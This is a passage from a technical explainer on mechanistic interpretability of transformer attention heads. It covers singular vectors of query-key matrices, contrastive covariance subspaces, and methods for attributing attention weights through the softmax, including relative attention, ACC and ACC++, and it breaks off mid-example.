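Pan and colleagues also measured the angle between the two vectors in each pair. A pair whose vectors point in nearly the same direction makes patches attend to similar patches, while a pair whose vectors are at right angles makes them attend to something different. They averaged the similarity over pairs, giving more weight to pairs with larger singular values on the assumption that such pairs matter more. In many of the 16 models they examined, the vectors were most similar in early layers and less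 similar in later ones, which suggests a shift from grouping similar patches to gathering context. In some models trained without labels, the similarity rose again in the last layers.

More recent work treats singular vectors as features from the start. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, take automated labelling, a method first used to describe features, and apply it to the singular vectors of heads in ten language models. An automatic label can describe which tokens match a direction, but it cannot show whether the model uses that direction as a unit.

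### Reasons to doubt that singular vectors are features

The singular vectors on each side are orthogonal, but features need not be, and thousands of features cannot all be orthogonal in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Each head in the model also has only 64 pairs of singular vectors, but it might respond to more than 64 pairs of features.

The SVD is also limited to pairing each query-side direction with a single key-side direction, as QK diagonalization was. Wynroe and Sharkey found two query features for names that interact with the same key feature. If $a$ and $b$ are the directions of two such query features and $c$ is the key feature's direction, their parts of the matrix add up to $a c^\top + b c^\top = (a+b)\,c^\top$. This sum has rank one, so its SVD has a single query-side direction, which is halfway between $a$ and $b$ if they have equal lengths.

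The split is also unreliable when singular values are equal or nearly equal. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, rotating $u_1$ and $u_2$ within their plane and $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same angle gives another valid SVD of the same matrix. Suppose both singular values are 2, the query position's vector is $u_1$ and the key position's vector is $v_1$. The score is then a single term of 2, but after a 45-degree rotation it is two terms of 1. Both splits are equally correct. When the singular values are close but not equal, the SVD gives a unique answer, but a small change in the weights can rotate the vectors by a large angle.

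Singular values in real heads are fairly close together. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) measured them in five language models. In a typical GPT-2 head, the top 49 of the 64 singular vector pairs account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values, and the first pair accounts for only about 5%. Lee's figures imply that neighbouring singular values in the middle of the list typically differ by about 1%.

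The scores that these heads produce on real text are much simpler. Lee took the table of scores for every pair of positions in a text, subtracted each row's average, and applied the SVD. Two components accounted for 90% of the variance in GPT-2, and 8 to 11 did in the other four models. The weights alone do not produce this simplicity, so it must come from the residual vectors in the text. But this result does not show that the scores are simple in terms of the QK matrix's own singular vectors, because a single pair of features would produce a one-component table even if each feature were spread evenly over all 64 directions.

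### A toy model in which features and singular vectors align

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask why singular vectors and features should match. They built a toy model that represents 20 known features in 10 dimensions. Each token's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by a random strength, and the model has to recover those strengths from the vector. The model also has an attention head that should attend to a token when a chosen feature is present at the query position and its partner is present at the key position. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

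Without the head, the 20 features form ten pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. Adding a head that should respond to one chosen pair of features produces a QK matrix with one large singular value, whose singular vectors align with those two features. The two features also become orthogonal to all the others. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head has to respond to 20 pairs, and all 40 features align with singular vectors. The pairs with the highest target scores have the largest singular values.

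The objection about right angles does not apply to the toy model, because the features themselves move to right angles during training. In a run with four pairs, the singular vector for the most important query feature settled after about 1,500 training steps. The singular vector for the next feature kept moving until about step 4,000, and that feature then moved abruptly to a right angle with the first. Franco and colleagues attribute the move to the part of the loss that rewards accurate recovery of the features, since overlapping features are harder to tell apart. They prove a version of this for two pairs with an explicit penalty on overlap. A language model's loss has no such term. Overlap might still hurt its predictions, but the proof does not establish that.

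Their main theorem keeps the features fixed and trains only the head. Let the columns of $X$ be the query-side features and the columns of $Y$ the key-side features, and suppose the head should respond only to $x_1$ with $y_1$. After training, the QK matrix is

$$W_{QK} \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1\, y_1^\top (YY^\top)^{-1}$$

This matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors are "whitened" versions of $x_1$ and $y_1$, tilted away from directions where many other features lie, so that those features interfere less with detecting the chosen pair. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors line up exactly with $x_1$ and $y_1$.

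The theorem assumes that the head learns to imitate an attention pattern produced by a matrix of whitened features, and shows that training recovers this matrix and no other. The whitening is therefore part of the assumed target. This target is reasonable, because the matrix is the least-squares fit to a score of 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for all others, but the theorem doesn't show that a language model would learn it.

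Real features are also far from evenly spread. For $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, Franco and colleagues write $XX^\top = \frac{N}{D}(I + E)$ and measure the unevenness as the largest factor by which $E$ stretches any vector. Another of their theorems guarantees approximate alignment when this factor is well below 1. For the SAE features of GPT-2 small, it is between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, so the theorem doesn't cover that model.

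To test cases the theorem doesn't cover, they froze the toy model's features and stretched them along one random direction until they were about as uneven as GPT-2's. The average cosine similarity between the chosen features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random direction in ten dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.6 with the closest of ten mutually perpendicular directions. Correcting for the whitening improved the match considerably, but making this correction in a language model requires knowing how its features are arranged, which is part of what the method is meant to reveal.

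A similar problem arises when a head has too few dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten feature pairs to respond to. The pairs with the highest target scores kept their own singular vectors, while the least important pairs shared the vector pair with the smallest singular value. The head could no longer distinguish features that shared a vector, so it could respond to a feature from one pair together with a feature from another.

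### Looking for alignment in language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment instead. If the features that attract a head's attention line up with its singular vectors, and only a few of them are present, then only a few terms should account for the attention. They split relative attention in place of the raw score, because the softmax depends on differences between positions. For $N$ terms $t_1, \dots, t_N$, they measure sparsity as

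$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n |t_n|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n t_n^2}$$

An $S$ of 1 means all terms have the same magnitude, and $1/N$ means only one is nonzero. If four of 64 terms are equal and the others are zero, $S$ is 4/64, or about 0.06. Unlike the number of terms the noise rule keeps, $S$ does not fall just because positive and negative terms cancel. In the example with 34 terms of +1 and 30 of −1, $S$ is 1.

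As the toy model trains, $S$ falls for inputs that contain features the head should respond to, and it is much higher for inputs that don't. Franco and colleagues saw a similar fall in Pythia-160M, a language model with public copies from many stages of its training. They used one indirect object prompt and 12 heads that earlier work had identified as part of the circuit. The average clearly fell, but some heads did not become very sparse.

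A few large singular values could make the terms sparse without any alignment. But randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same eliminated the fall in $S$. The sparsity therefore depends on how the head's directions relate to the vectors in the text, not just on the sizes of the singular values. This is the best evidence for alignment in a real model.

The control only partly answers the objection about near-equal singular values. It randomly rotates all the vectors, which generally produces a different QK matrix with different scores, but the objection concerns rotations that mix only neighbouring singular vectors and leave the matrix almost unchanged. If those rotations also made the terms less sparse, we would have better evidence that the individual singular vectors are special, and not just the group they belong to.

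The largest terms in Pythia often come from the smallest singular values. This is possible because a term also depends on the two projections, which can be large enough to make up for a small singular value. The Pythia result fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding that the directions their optimiser chose reproduced GPT-2's output better than those with the largest singular values. It also undermines the weighting by singular value that Pan and colleagues used for vision models.

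The same finding fits poorly with the toy model, in which the most important pairs of features have the largest singular values. When that model has too many pairs, several of them share the direction with the smallest singular value. If Pythia's heads behaved the same way, the directions that contribute most to attention would be among those most likely to mix features.

Franco and colleagues also counted the fewest terms whose sum reaches the full relative attention, which restates the earlier noise rule. One to four terms were typically enough in the Pythia heads. Over 128 prompts in GPT-2 small, the number varied between heads but was usually small. They use these counts as a rough guide to how many features each head responds to. But cancellation can make such counts small in any basis, and they applied the rotation control to $S$, not to the counts. Even without cancellation, one term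 can combine two matches, as in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example.

Their theory and toy model also cover only one head at a time. The heads in a layer read the same residual stream, but each has its own orthogonal singular vectors. A feature can align with singular vectors in several heads, but a set of features that aligns with one head's singular vectors need not align with another's. Franco and colleagues leave open how a model would divide its features among many heads.

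They did not compare singular vectors with known features in a language model, which they considered outside the paper's scope. Instead, they point to studies in which directions found with the SVD were interpretable or affected the model's behaviour. Some singular vectors might follow directions that many features share, and a direction that mixes two related features could also have a sensible description and a measurable effect.

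## Finding query-key subspaces from contrasting examples

One can start from a property, such as the category of a word, and look for the directions a head uses to compare it, instead of taking directions from the head's weights. Lee and colleagues do this with a method they call contrastive covariance, which needs example prompts but no training or dictionary of features.

### How the contrast isolates a property

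The outer product $qk^\top$ of a query and a key is a table that multiplies every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key. Its diagonal entries add up to the attention score. Lee and colleagues pair each query with a key that matches it on the chosen property, $k_+$, and one that does not, $k_-$. Ideally, the two keys are alike in every other way. The method averages the outer products for each kind of key and subtracts:

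$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q k_-^\top]$$

The parts that the two keys share cancel out. The parts of the query unrelated to the property also disappear, provided that they vary independently of it and average to zero. Only the interaction due to the match remains. The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ sum to the average amount by which a match raises the score.

The last step is an SVD of the difference, $\Delta C = \sum_n \sigma_n u_n v_n^\top$. Lee and colleagues treat the property's rank as the number of singular values needed for their squares to reach 99% of the total over all singular values. The corresponding $u_n$ span the property's subspace in the queries, and the $v_n$ span its subspace in the keys. Subtracting before the SVD matters because subspaces computed separately for the two conditions overlap, according to *PRISM-Δ* (2026), which uses a similar difference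 to steer models towards highlighted parts of a prompt.

A singular value of $\Delta C$ measures how strongly queries and keys vary together in the chosen examples, whereas a singular value of the weights measures how strongly the head could respond to a pair of directions. A large singular value of $\Delta C$ need not mean a large effect on the score, because the pair adds $\sigma_n u_n^\top v_n$ to the average difference in score. This contribution is zero if the two directions are orthogonal.

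The result also depends on the head's internal coordinates, unlike an SVD of the QK matrix. Doubling one coordinate of every query and halving the same coordinate of every key changes no score, but it can change the singular vectors of $\Delta C$ and how many of them the 99% rule keeps.

### A task with known answers

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on a task in which they knew the right subspaces. The head receives 16 items and a selector. Each item's vector encodes two hidden properties and one of ten labels. The selector encodes the two properties of one item, but in different directions, and the head has to find that item and output its label. Each property is a list of numbers, which are either a mix of +1s and −1s or drawn from a normal distribution. The length of the list is the property's true rank.

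The method recovered both ranks when the head had enough dimensions for the two properties together. In a 16-dimensional head, a property made of three signs appeared as the eight corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys at the same corner.

To test the subspaces, Lee and colleagues took the keys at two positions and swapped only the parts that lie in a property's key subspace. With $P = VV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the selected $v_n$, the new keys are

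$$\tilde{k}_1 = k_1 + P(k_2 - k_1), \qquad \tilde{k}_2 = k_2 + P(k_1 - k_2)$$

Swapping both properties moved all the attention from the original item to the other one. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when the two properties' subspaces took up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because then even a random swap replaces almost the whole key.

The method fails when the properties need more dimensions than the head has. Two properties of rank 6 need 12 dimensions, so they overlap in an eight-dimensional head. The recovered ranks are then wrong, and parts of one property interact with parts of the other. Most of the heads still reached 99% accuracy, although the eight-dimensional ones dropped to about 85% when the properties were continuous. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this compression possible, since the right item only needs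 to score higher than the others. A head can therefore be accurate even when its properties overlap too much for the method to separate them. Nobody knows how common this is in language models, whose heads may compare far more than two properties.

Even when the head had enough room, it usually matched each number in a list separately, so a "three-dimensional property" could really be three one-dimensional ones. The method recovered the group the researchers had defined rather than the units the head used.

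### Categories in a list

For a test in language models, Lee and colleagues used heads that pick out items of a requested kind. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues had found such heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, 2025). They inserted the heads' queries from a prompt that asks for a fruit into a prompt that asks for something else. In 86% of cases, the model then favoured the item that fitted the first request. The same heads worked almost as well for people's professions (84%) but hardly at all for rhymes (4%). The queries evidently carry the category, but this experiment does not show which of their dimensions carry it.

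Lee and colleagues built 2,000 prompts for Llama 3.1-8B, each with a list of items followed by a request for one category. They chose the three heads whose attention most favoured the requested items. They took the query from the last token, the matching keys from items in the requested category, and the other keys from the remaining items. They computed a separate $\Delta C$ for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and each had rank one.

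This is limited evidence of a one-dimensional "fruit" feature. If every query in the sample asks for fruit, and the remaining variation in the queries is unrelated to the keys, then $\Delta C$ is the average query times the difference between two average keys. That product has rank one no matter how the head represents fruit. The query-side direction would also include anything else the queries have in common.

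The five directions together are more informative. When Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto the subspace spanned by these directions, both formed clusters in matching arrangements. With 13 categories, related ones such as countries, states and cities lay close together. Swapping two keys' components in this subspace moved attention from an item in the requested category to one in another category, much more effectively than swapping their components in a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use something outside this subspace.

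### Which box is the jam in?

The other test uses prompts that describe objects in lettered boxes and end with a question about where one is. A model could answer by order (the jam came second, so find the second box) or by word (find the box that goes with "jam"). In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models combine these two strategies with a third, in which the model has already identified the answer in an earlier step and looks for that token directly. In lists of 20 groups, order dominated at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle.

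Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts with nine objects each, and studied the nine heads in Llama 3.1-8B that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they asked about the same object every time, shuffled the list, and compared the box in the right place with the other boxes. To isolate the word, they copied each prompt and replaced only the object in question, so that "the jam is in box Z" became "the pen is in box Z", with the same box in the same place in the list.

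The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical subspace, which encodes the word, had rank 9 or 10. The low rank of order is informative because nine places in a list could take up as many as eight dimensions. The lexical rank doesn't just reflect the number of objects either, since the ranks levelled off as Lee and colleagues added more. Nine places in two or three dimensions can't all be at right angles, so the head must represent some of them similarly. That would fit another result from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found that when a model relies on order in the middle of a long list, its wrong answers tend to be near the right place.

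Swapping either the order part or the lexical part of two keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The order subspace also worked for objects that Lee and colleagues hadn't used to find it. They also ran the category and box experiments on Qwen 3-4B.

All these swaps change the keys, so they do not test the query-side subspaces. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested both sides on a related task, in which the prompt swaps the contents of two boxes before the question. For each box and its original object, Oh and Demberg averaged a group of heads' queries and keys over 100 prompts. They then used the differences between these averages to shift a query or key from one box to another. The table gives the typical factor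 by which these shifts changed the ratio of attention on the new target to attention on the original one, converted from their logarithms.

| What they shifted | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 14 | 1.2 |
| Keys | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Query and keys | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Query and keys, expected if they match | about 1 | about 1 |
| Random direction | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In Gemma, shifting either the query or the key redirects attention, and shifting both cancels the effect, as expected if the heads match queries to keys. In Llama, shifting the query has no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, and shifting both does not cancel the effect. Lee and colleagues found aligned queries and keys in this same Llama model. The results do not contradict each other, since the tasks differ and the heads may too, but they are a reason to test the query side of Lee and colleagues' subspaces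 directly.

### Splitting a score by projection

Once they have the subspaces, Lee and colleagues split the query into three parts. If the columns of $U_{\text{order}}$ and $U_{\text{lex}}$ are the query-side directions of each property, then $P_{\text{order}} = U_{\text{order}}U_{\text{order}}^\top$ and $P_{\text{lex}} = U_{\text{lex}}U_{\text{lex}}^\top$ project a vector onto the two subspaces, and

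$$q_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\,q, \qquad q_{\text{lex}} = P_{\text{lex}}(q - q_{\text{order}}), \qquad q_{\text{rest}} = q - q_{\text{order}} - q_{\text{lex}}$$

The three parts add up to the query, so their dot products with any key add up to the score:

$$s_{qk} = q_{\text{order}}^\top k + q_{\text{lex}}^\top k + q_{\text{rest}}^\top k$$

This decomposition is exact, but it splits only the query. The order term sums the interactions between the order part of the query and every part of the key, like a row total in a table of feature pairs. Projecting the key as well would separate the order-order interaction from the others.

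The shares also depend on which projection comes first, unless the subspaces are at right angles. For example, suppose a two-dimensional head has order direction $(1, 0)$ and lexical direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A query of $(2, 1)$ and a key of $(1, 1)$ then give a score of 3.

| Projected first | Order | Lexical | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 2.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 | 3.00 |
| Lexical | 0.80 | 2.80 | −0.60 | 3.00 |

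Order accounts for most of the score in one row and lexical information for most of it in the other, because whichever subspace comes first gets the overlap. Both rows have an unexplained part even though the two directions span the whole space. Making the second direction perpendicular to the first would remove this part, but the shares would still depend on which subspace comes first.

Lee and colleagues project onto the order subspace first because it has fewer dimensions. In their example, one head seems to rely more on lexical information than on order, though they note that this may be because the lexical subspace is larger. The split also shows that one of the two properties raises the scores of some wrong boxes, which the attention weights might hide. Part of the score remains unexplained and could include the third strategy that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, which Lee and colleagues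 did not look for.

### The cost of naming the property first

The main limitation, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that a researcher has to know what to look for. For features the researcher didn't think of, contrastive covariance can only show that part of the score is unexplained, whereas a dictionary of features can find unexpected matches. Some of what models represent would be hard to guess. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small model's weights without choosing properties beforehand and found a value subcomponent that responds to words for positions in time and, to a lesser extent, in space, such as "December", "South" and "far".

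A model can use the same property in more than one way, so choosing the right property may not be enough. The heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied look for a category when the question comes after the list. When the question comes first, the model relies more on marking whether each item matches as it reads the list. A contrast between matching and non-matching items could then pick up this mark instead of the category.

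Other methods that start from a chosen property share this problem. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations, and multiplying its directions by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ gives the corresponding directions in a head's queries and keys. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing 8 dimensions found this way from the queries and keys of a small model reduced the attention weight on the bracket that the model should match by 0.78 on average. Removing the probe directions from the residual stream had only a weak effect. The probes had found directions that matter for attention, but they had not captured the whole mechanism.

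### Comparing two curves

A property may also be a quantity, such as how far along a line of text the model is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines, but its input is tokens, without character counts.

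The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicts the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. The line width, which the model represents at each line break, lies on a similar curve.

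A single direction would not work for the comparison. If one number encodes the count $i$ and another encodes the width $w$, a bilinear score can only multiply them. The product $iw$ keeps growing as either number grows, and has no peak where they match. On a circle, the query can be $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ and the key $(\cos\theta_w, \sin\theta_w)$. If the head's weights also rotate the query by an angle $\varphi$, the score is

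$$\cos(\theta_i + \varphi - \theta_w)$$

which is highest when the width is ahead of the count by a fixed amount. The real curves are more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. They trained one probe for each count and each width, and passed them through the query and key weights of one such head. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width probes never rises much above 0.25. In the head's own space it reaches almost 1, at widths slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

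The combined output of several heads with different offsets distinguishes how many characters are left. One head is not enough, because its output can be about the same with 5 characters left as with 17.

Single pairs of directions describe this mechanism badly, and the natural unit is the whole two-dimensional subspace. In the circle example with no rotation, the score is $\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_w + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_w$. A perfect match at 0 degrees gets its whole score from the first term, one at 90 degrees gets it all from the second, and one at 45 degrees gets half from each. The attribution changes along the circle although the head does the same thing at every angle. An SVD of the weights does not identify a better pair of directions, because a rotation has equal singular values and so no preferred axes.

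Feature pairs have the same problem. Ten features cover the range of character counts, each active over one stretch of the curve. On one prompt, the top QK attribution paired "35–50 characters so far" with "the previous line had 40–60 characters". This pairing is correct, but fully describing the one rule would take many such pairs. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

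Still, they needed the features to find the rule. They had started with probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they did not know to treat character count and line width as separate quantities. Contrastive covariance would have had the same problem, since defining a match here requires knowing that the width should be slightly larger than the count. Researchers can use an unsupervised dictionary to identify a relevant property, then use a subspace method to describe it more simply.

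In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same arrangement of curves in Llama-3.1-70B as in Haiku. It appears in three heads that track how much of a sentence or string remains. When a prompt contains random strings of equal length, the keys at the end of earlier strings encode that length, and the queries encode the position in the current string. In two of the heads, queries and keys align best when the position is about equal to the length, while the third head responds earlier. All three heads share one set of keys, so the difference in timing must come from their queries.

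## Attributing attention weights through the softmax

Feature pairs, singular vectors and contrastive subspaces can all split an attention score into parts. But because the softmax normalizes scores across key positions, the same part of a score can account for most of a position's attention or none of it, depending on the scores at other positions.

### Removing a contribution from one position or from several

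In the invented "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the score between the second "Mary" and "Sue" was 5.8. The match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" contributed 3.0 of this, and the match between the two aunt-or-uncle features 1.6. Suppose the only other key positions are the first "Mary", with a score of 4.8, and the first "Aunt", with 2.8. If all three scores have been divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the softmax gives "Sue" a weight of 0.705.

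| Positions that lose 1.6 | Scores for "Sue", "Mary" and "Aunt" | Weight on "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8, 4.8, 2.8 | 0.705 |
| "Sue" | 4.2, 4.8, 2.8 | 0.326 |
| "Sue" and "Mary" | 4.2, 3.2, 2.8 | 0.619 |
| All three | 4.2, 3.2, 1.2 | 0.705 |

If the aunt-or-uncle match raises only the score of "Sue", losing it cuts the weight on "Sue" by more than half. But the first "Mary", the token with the closest score, is part of the same aunt's name, so the same feature could well be active there too. In that case the match does little to separate the two scores, and losing it barely changes the weight.

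The last row follows from the form of the softmax. Write $z_j$ for the scaled score of key position $j$ and $\alpha_j$ for its weight, and suppose that every score contains the same amount $c$, so that $z_j = c + r_j$. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{c + r_k}}{\sum_j e^{c + r_j}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{r_k}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{r_j}} = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

and $c$ has no effect. A list of QK attributions can contain many terms of this kind. A query feature paired with the key-side decoder bias adds almost the same amount at every key position, because the bias is the same everywhere and only the normalisation divisor varies. With 100 active query features there are 100 such terms, and they can be large without affecting where the head attends. Terms that pair the query-side bias with a key feature do not cancel, because the feature is active at some positions and not at others. The term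 that draws some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to correct answers is one of these.

The softmax does preserve differences between scores. Dividing one weight by another removes the sum in the denominator, which leaves

$$\log \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_j} = z_k - z_j$$

"Sue" outscores the first "Mary" by 1.0, so it gets $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as much attention. This score difference splits exactly into terms, just as a single score does. The terms explain why "Sue" gets more attention than the first "Mary", but the last position in a 30-token prompt can attend to 29 tokens besides "Sue", and each needs its own comparison.

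Kamath and colleagues have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. With 100 active features at each of 30 positions, a single head has about 300,000 feature pairs for the last query alone.

### Saturation

A weight also responds more to its own score at some levels than at others. Taking logarithms gives $\log \alpha_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiating this gives

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial z_k} = \alpha_k (1 - \alpha_k), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial z_j} = -\alpha_k\, \alpha_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

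The first expression peaks at 0.25, when the weight is one half, and approaches 0 as the weight approaches 0 or 1. For "Sue" it is 0.705 × 0.295, or about 0.21. If the score for "Sue" drops by 1.6, a linear estimate from this slope gives a weight of 0.37, fairly close to the true 0.33. But if "Sue" had started with a weight of 0.999, the same drop would only have lowered it to 0.995.

Saturation can hide the effects of redundant matches. Suppose two matches each add 10 to a position's score, for a total of 20, and the only other position scores 0. Removing either match leaves a score of 10 and a weight above 0.9999. Someone who tested the matches one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both lowers the weight to 0.5.

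### Relative attention

One way around these problems is to find a simpler quantity that follows the weight closely enough. Relative attention is a key position's score minus the average score of the others. With $m$ key positions it is

$$\tilde z_k = z_k - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq k} z_j$$

For "Sue" this is 5.8 − 3.8 = 2.0. Anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels, as it does in the softmax. Relative attention is also still bilinear, because it equals the score that the query would give to a single made-up vector, the target's residual vector minus the average of the others:

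$$\tilde z_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; x_q^\top W_{QK} \Big( x_k - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq k} x_j \Big)$$

The vectors here are the normalised ones that the head reads. All the earlier ways of splitting a score also work on relative attention. Franco and colleagues split relative attention along singular vectors when they looked for sparsity in Pythia and GPT-2.

Relative attention has one useful guarantee. If a position's weight is above the uniform share $1/m$, its relative attention is positive. To prove this, note that $\alpha_k > 1/m$ means

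$$e^{z_k} > \frac{1}{m} \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The exponential function is convex, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average score $\bar z$. Hence $e^{z_k} > e^{\bar z}$, so $z_k > \bar z$. Relative attention simplifies to $\frac{m}{m-1}(z_k - \bar z)$, so it is also positive.

The same result implies that if relative attention is zero or negative, the weight is at most $1/m$. Removing enough from a score to bring relative attention down to zero therefore also removes any preference for that position.

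The converse is false, because a key can have positive relative attention and still receive less than the uniform share of weight. With three keys scoring 2, 3 and −8, the relative attention of the first is 2 − (3 − 8)/2 = 4.5, yet its weight is only 0.27, below the uniform share of one third. The third key pulls the average down even though the softmax gives it almost no weight. If its score fell to −80, the first key's relative attention would rise to 40.5 and its weight would stay at 0.27. The sign of relative attention can therefore be a misleading guide to the weight, and its size is even less reliable.

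### Attention-causal communication

In 2025, Franco and Crovella introduced attention-causal communication (ACC), a tracing method built on relative attention. Their poster on the method, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the task for a head that attends from one token to another as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written into that subspace.

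They name two obstacles: there are infinitely many subspaces to choose from, and attention is nonlinear. The singular vectors of the QK matrix reduce the first problem to a choice among at most 64 directions per side in GPT-2 small. Relative attention deals with the second, and the search then has two steps:

1. Split the relative attention into one term per singular vector pair. Keep the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total. Their directions span the subspace.
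2. Split the residual vector into the outputs of earlier components, and compute how much each contributes through that subspace. Keep the smallest set of components whose contributions reach the total.

Because the terms in each step add up, taking them from largest to smallest always gives the smallest set for that step, though doing the two steps in sequence may not give the best combination. If the normalisation divisors stay fixed, removing the selected contributions brings relative attention to zero or below, so the guarantee applies and the weight falls to the uniform share or less.

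This makes the selected signals causes of the attention in a fairly strong sense. The method finds them from one ordinary run of the model, without a sparse autoencoder or activation patching. Activation patching, the usual technique, copies activations from one run into another, which requires many runs and often a second set of prompts.

Franco and Crovella applied ACC to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B on three tasks involving indirect object identification, gendered pronouns and number comparison. The subspaces were consistently small. Circuits assembled from the signals performed about as well as those from other methods. Intervening on the signals changed the models' task performance, although it barely changed the direction of the residual vectors.

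Some of the signals involved attention sinks, which are positions, typically the first token, where heads place attention that isn't useful elsewhere. ACC traced this behaviour to what Franco and Crovella call control signals. On the indirect object task, they found control signals on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma. Some of the singular vectors involved are nearly identical across several heads, which suggests that the heads share a mechanism. A signal that raises a sink's score lowers the weights on all other positions, but splitting only the score for "Sue" would miss it.

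The linear stand-in also often makes ACC remove more from a score than is needed to lower the weight. Taking about 1.57 off the score of "Sue" would lower its weight to one third, but ACC must remove its full relative attention of 2.0. The gap widens when some positions have very low scores. If "Aunt" scored −20 instead of 2.8, the relative attention of "Sue" would be 13.4, and ACC would collect signals until they added up to that much, although removing 1.7 would be enough.

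### Candidates and their contributions to every key

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, dropped the stand-in and worked with the attention weight itself. Their revised method, ACC++, looks for a small set of signals whose removal would bring the weight below a chosen threshold. (They also changed how the method handles biases and rotary position embeddings.)

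ACC picks one subspace for the whole head and then identifies which components wrote into it. ACC++ treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, the earlier components are 108 heads, nine MLPs and the input embedding. Each can write along 64 directions, which makes 7,552 candidates on each of the query and key sides.

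The method then builds a table $C$ with one row per candidate and one column per key position. On the query side, let $o_c$ be what component $c$ wrote at the query position. The row for component $c$ and singular vector pair $n$ has the entries

$$C_{(c,n),\,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(o_c^\top u_n)\;\sigma_n\;(v_n^\top x_j)$$

Each entry is the amount the candidate adds to the score of key $j$, and each column adds up to that key's scaled score. Unlike the estimates in Franco and Crovella's 2024 method, the entries are exact when the divisors are fixed, because they include how far the key's vector extends along $v_n$.

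On the key side, the roles are reversed. If $o_{c,j}$ is what component $c$ wrote at key position $j$, the entry is

$$C_{(c,n),\,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(x_q^\top u_n)\;\sigma_n\;(v_n^\top o_{c,j})$$

A key-side candidate therefore covers everything the component wrote along one direction at all the key positions, not just at the target.

### Integrated gradients

To rank the candidates, one needs to know how much each affects the target's weight, and the slope of the softmax is a poor guide when the weight is near 0 or 1. ACC++ uses integrated gradients, a general attribution method from 2017 that averages the slope along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path starts with every score at zero, where attention is uniform, and scales all the scores up together until they reach their real values. If $\alpha_j(t)$ is the weight of key $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$, candidate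 $i$ gets

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \alpha_k(t)\, \Big( C_{ik} - \sum_j C_{ij}\, \alpha_j(t) \Big)\, dt$$

Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps. The bracket is the candidate's contribution to the target minus its attention-weighted average contribution to all the keys. Relative attention uses an unweighted average instead, so a key with a very low score can distort it. Here, such a key's influence on the average fades as its attention weight shrinks along the path.

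The calculation works for any set of rows that add up to the scores, so one can try it on the "Sue" example. Suppose that the aunt-or-uncle match also raises the score of the first "Mary", that 1.2 of every score is the same at all three positions, and that some other signals favour the rivals:

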